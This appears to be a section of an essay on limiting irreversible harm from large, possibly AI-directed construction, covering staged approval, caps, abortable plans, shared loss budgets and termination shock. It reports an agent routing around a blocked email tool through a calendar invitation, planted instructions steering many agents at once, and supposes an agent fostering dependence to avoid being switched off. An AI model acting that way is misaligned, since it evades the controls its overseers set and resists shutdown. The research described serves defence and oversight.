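The study doesn't have to be very good. If it had only an even chance of detecting the damage, waiting would be worth 9.6, and it would beat building now as long as that chance was above about 15%. But the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if study can't resolve the doubt. A year spent studying CFCs in 1930 would probably have found nothing wrong with them. The chapter adds that waiting can itself do harm, as when governments put off cutting emissions while the climate warms. In a study it describes of Costa Rican forests, waiting to learn had some value, but this mattered much less than how one valued the forests'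 benefits to the rest of the world.

In July 2026, New York's governor halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the pause lasts up to a year. That is enough time to model the load on the grid, but probably not to observe a slow decline in groundwater.

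### Building a little to find out

Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by building something. For example, Fisher and Hanemann describe oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill a test well to learn whether there is enough to sell. In such cases the argument favours some early building. Fisher and Hanemann think people can usually learn about environmental harm without causing it, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. An industry that nobody has built before falls somewhere in between, which is a good reason for *pilot projects*.

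Running the first desalination plant would test the forecast for its outlet within months, but it would not reveal harm that begins only at a larger scale. If the gulf's circulation fails when 25 plants are running, people would see no warning of it even with ten plants running.

*Staged approval* deals with this by requiring permission for each expansion, but every stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. If the slowest effect takes five years to show and each stage at most doubles the number of plants, going from one plant to 40 takes six stages, or thirty years. A builder that doubled its plants every year would have 32 by the time the first one's effects became visible. Better monitoring is therefore worth a lot of money, since halving the detection time would save fifteen years.

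Somebody also has to be willing to refuse the next stage. At Vajont, the company that was filling the reservoir made that decision itself.

### Caps on energy, land and copying

A cap limits a project even if nobody has predicted what it will damage. Each kind of cap covers some harms and misses others.

| Cap on | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Waste heat, demand for cooling water, emissions from fuel | Harm that takes little energy, such as a gas that destroys ozone |
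| Land | Loss of forests, farms and homes on the site | Harm that spreads through air or water |
| Machines that build more machines | Growth too fast for people to monitor | Harm from machines that already exist |

A cap on copying matters most for automated industry, because it can grow without hiring anyone. A regulator could, for example, license each new robot factory and let their number double no more than once every five years.

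Caps on single sites are easy to get round. In November 2026 voters in Sunbury, Ohio, barred data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). If every town had the same rule, a company that wanted 1,000 megawatts could build 40 sites of 25. No town would have a very large data centre, but the region's power stations would burn as much fuel as they would for a single 1,000-megawatt site.

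### Plans that people can undo

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) also uses the example of the self-copying pink paint. Switching off the AI may leave the tiny machines in the paint running. In an abortable plan, the AI builds the machines so that one command makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. If people abort the plan partway through, the world ends up almost as it was before the plan began.

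A builder could give its robots permission to copy themselves for only a week at a time, so that they stop copying unless somebody renews the permission. The mechanism would have to be extremely reliable. If it failed in one robot in a thousand, then out of a million robots, a thousand would keep copying themselves. If their number doubled every year, there would be about a million again in ten years.

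Being able to abort a project limits how long harm lasts, if people notice the harm in time. But aborting a project can't bring back an extinct species, and large structures take a long time to remove. In 1992, the US Congress passed the law for removing two dams from the Elwha River in Washington State, but the government didn't begin removing them until 2011 and finished in 2014. Salmon have since returned upstream.

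### One account for many agents

Limits on individual agents can fail even when every agent obeys them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000. Their owner can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's prices jump, every agent has a good reason to buy at once. Every order is within the limit, but the agents together exceed the owner's daily tolerance in all 300 simulated runs.

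The proposed remedy is a single running account, kept by a trusted program that the agents can't alter. Before an action takes effect, the program deducts a pessimistic estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund, repair or cancellation. The true loss should exceed this estimate only one time in 20. In the simulation, the owner loses 25% of an order's value on average, but the program deducts 52%. A $20,000 order therefore uses up $10,400, and the program rejects the 25th such order because the account can't cover it.

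| Number of agents | Average loss with separate limits, as a multiple of the tolerable loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

With the shared budget, the loss stayed at about half the tolerable level no matter how many agents there were. But the program let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait for a new budget.

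Mohammadi also tested a simpler safeguard that stops every agent once the losses reach the limit. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit when losses were visible immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when they took as long to appear as the rush lasted. Environmental damage often takes years to appear, so a builder has even more reason to count the expected loss before acting.

Limiting each agent separately is not enough, because agents can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of draining a well on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more do it on the same day is less than one in ten billion. If they all run the same model and read the same drought warning, there may be a 1% chance that all 50 do it. Both cases average half a drained well per day, so an inspector who looked only at the average would see no difference.

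To find out whether real agents behave this way, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 records of agents from two public benchmarks. About 22% of the agents' actions, such as payments and deletions, affected something outside the agent. The choice of these actions depended mostly on the task and much less on the individual agent. When an attacker hid an instruction in a shared document, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it took the same outside action, even though their users had given them different tasks. These results are good evidence that agents fail together, but they don't show how often AI systems that build in the physical world would do so, because the tests covered office and customer-service work and the planted instructions were designed to cause trouble.

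The weakness of this approach is that it depends on pricing each action correctly. When the program charged half the correct amount, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the price jump also made orders harder to cancel, so that the owner recovered only a quarter of their value, the agents exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Pricing a lost wetland would be much harder than pricing a purchase order. Mohammadi suggests separate accounts for losses that have no common unit, which in construction might mean separate accounts for water, land and species.

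If the program doesn't recognise an action, it charges the highest price that might apply. This part of the design would suit construction well. Under this rule, releasing a new gas like a CFC would have been expensive until somebody had tested where it went.

### Grading actions by reversibility

Keeping an account like this requires knowing which actions people can undo. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a scale from L0 to L6 to grade what an AI agent does after an attacker has tried to mislead it. The last column of the table applies the scale to a building site.

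| Level | Definition | On a building site |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | Surveying the ground |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action | A locked valve stays shut |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user | Moving the user's fence |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | Felling the user's old oak |
| L4 | Affects somebody else | Muddying a neighbour's stream |
| L5 | Gives somebody new powers or access | Letting another firm's robots in |
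| L6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions | Muddying the stream, then letting the robots in |

The grades showed harm that a pass-or-fail score had missed. When a filter removed the agent's email tool, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but in one run the agent still reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar invitation.

Three leading AI models graded the same records and matched the formal scale in 86% to 97% of cases. But all three missed every escalating chain, grading it L4 based on its worst-looking single step. Large projects, like the road with 20 steep cuttings, can fail in this way.

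*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels tools instead of finished actions. The labels are pure (the tool only calculates), read, write (people can correct the change later) and destructive (they can't). Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient will have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive tool. Small models learned to do this with the tools they had trained on, but did it much less with new ones. An AI builder that keeps inventing machines would constantly face this problem, because each machine would be a new tool.

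Neither scheme measures size. Muddying one stream and flooding a valley where strangers live are both L4. Fixed labels also fail when the amount determines whether an effect is reversible. Pumping a little groundwater is reversible because rain refills the aquifer, but enough pumping makes the land sink permanently. A useful grade for construction would have to depend on how much everyone has already pumped, which a shared account records.

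### Projects that are dangerous to stop

All of these methods depend on people being able to stop a project safely. *Solar geoengineering* is the best-known exception. Aircraft would spray reflective particles, or sulphur gas that forms them, into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, lowering the world's average temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or so. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying to maintain the cooling.

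This makes the spraying quite reversible, but the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and the flights suddenly stopped, most of that warming would return within about a decade, several times faster than the world is warming now. Researchers call this *termination shock*. Crops and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if nobody had ever sprayed.

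Stopping suddenly would cause the harm here, for much the same reason that doing nothing is an unsafe baseline for an agent driving a car. A safe shutdown would have to be slow, so somebody would have to keep the aircraft flying until it was complete. Letting 1°C of suppressed warming return at an extra 0.1°C per decade would take a century.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than people had assumed. If a few powerful countries ran the programme and kept spare equipment, only an extreme catastrophe would prevent them from restarting it before much warming returned. That seems right for an accident at an airbase, but it is less reassuring if people stop because the particles turn out to be doing serious harm. They would then have to choose between that harm and the damage from rapid warming.

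The practical rule is to limit how much people depend on a project before its side effects are known. A programme that masked only 0.1°C of warming could stop at any time without much trouble. It would be harder to shut down a desalination network after the city it supplies had closed its old wells. An agent that wants to stay in operation would have a reason to encourage such dependence, because people hesitate to switch off something they rely on.

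### What the law already limits

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines serious incidents to include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes "serious harm to property or the environment" (Article 3(49)). Article 73 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report such incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Article 55 requires similar reporting from the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

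These duties begin after the harm has happened, which for an aquifer could be years after the pumping. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not planning a dam.

An older treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1976, comes closer to limiting size and permanence. It forbids countries to alter the environment for military or other hostile purposes in ways that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on one another. But Article III exempts peaceful projects.

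Local limits are much stricter. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected data centres. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and utility bills were a frequent complaint.

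Voters across Ohio overwhelmingly chose to restrict very large data centres (Costello and Nissley, 2026, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes ten Ohio cities and villages where a citizens' group backed changes to the local charter, and all ten passed. The vote in one of them, Trenton, blocked the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project. It also put in doubt a data centre already under construction (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Stopping a project during construction is expensive for the builder, which is another reason to hold such votes early.

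According to Ballotpedia, a measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, proposed requiring voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on a former car-factory site, where a developer wanted to build an $8 billion data centre.

No law seems to specifically cover construction directed by AI, but ordinary law still applies. A dam needs the same permits and environmental impact assessment whether a person or an AI system designed it, and the owner is responsible for the result. But these laws were written for projects that arrive slowly enough for officials to read the applications. They don't limit how fast a builder may copy its own factories, and few of them limit the combined effect of all the projects in a country.

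### Will competitors hold back too?

Binder expects that somebody will always allow the robots, and doubts that even an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to prevent it. The two would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them. Countries would also remain tempted to allow the robots, because if economies using them double every year, a country two years ahead of its rival has four times the output.

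In a simple model, a country gains 10 units by building fast, but doing so causes 8 units of damage to its own people and 8 to its only rival's people. Each number in the table is the result for the country making the choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −8 |
| Build fast | 2 | −6 |

Building fast is better for each country whatever the other does, but if both build fast, each loses 6.

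The problem disappears if the country that builds suffers all of the damage. It would bear the full 16 units and lose a net 6, so it would choose not to build even without a treaty. Many of the voters who rejected data centres were in this position, because they would have lived beside them.

A government can apply the same limit to every firm in its country, so that a contractor doesn't lose customers by being careful. A well-behaved company faced that problem in Critch's production web.

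A treaty can change the payoffs for countries. The Montreal Protocol, for example, bans trade in CFCs with countries that haven't joined. If a similar ban lowered a fast builder's payoff by 3 units, building fast while the rival held back would yield −1, and holding back would be better. The ban doesn't help while both countries are building fast, because neither is enforcing it yet. The Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only once it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption.

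CFCs were easier to restrict than automated industry would be. Few companies made them, substitutes were cheap, and no army depended on them. A government that wants factories for weapons may ignore a trade ban. With output doubling every year, inspectors would also have to detect cheating within months, though mines and power stations are hard to hide.

The evidence from American states so far goes somewhat against Binder. Limits on data centres have spread rather than just pushing projects across the border. By July 2026 fourteen state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new ones, according to Data Center Watch, and Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want a pause. Automated factories would be harder to refuse, because they would promise far more wealth and power. And one town, Harwood, did say yes. If the harm stays local, that decision affects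 Harwood and its neighbours, but one large country saying yes could be enough to harm the atmosphere.
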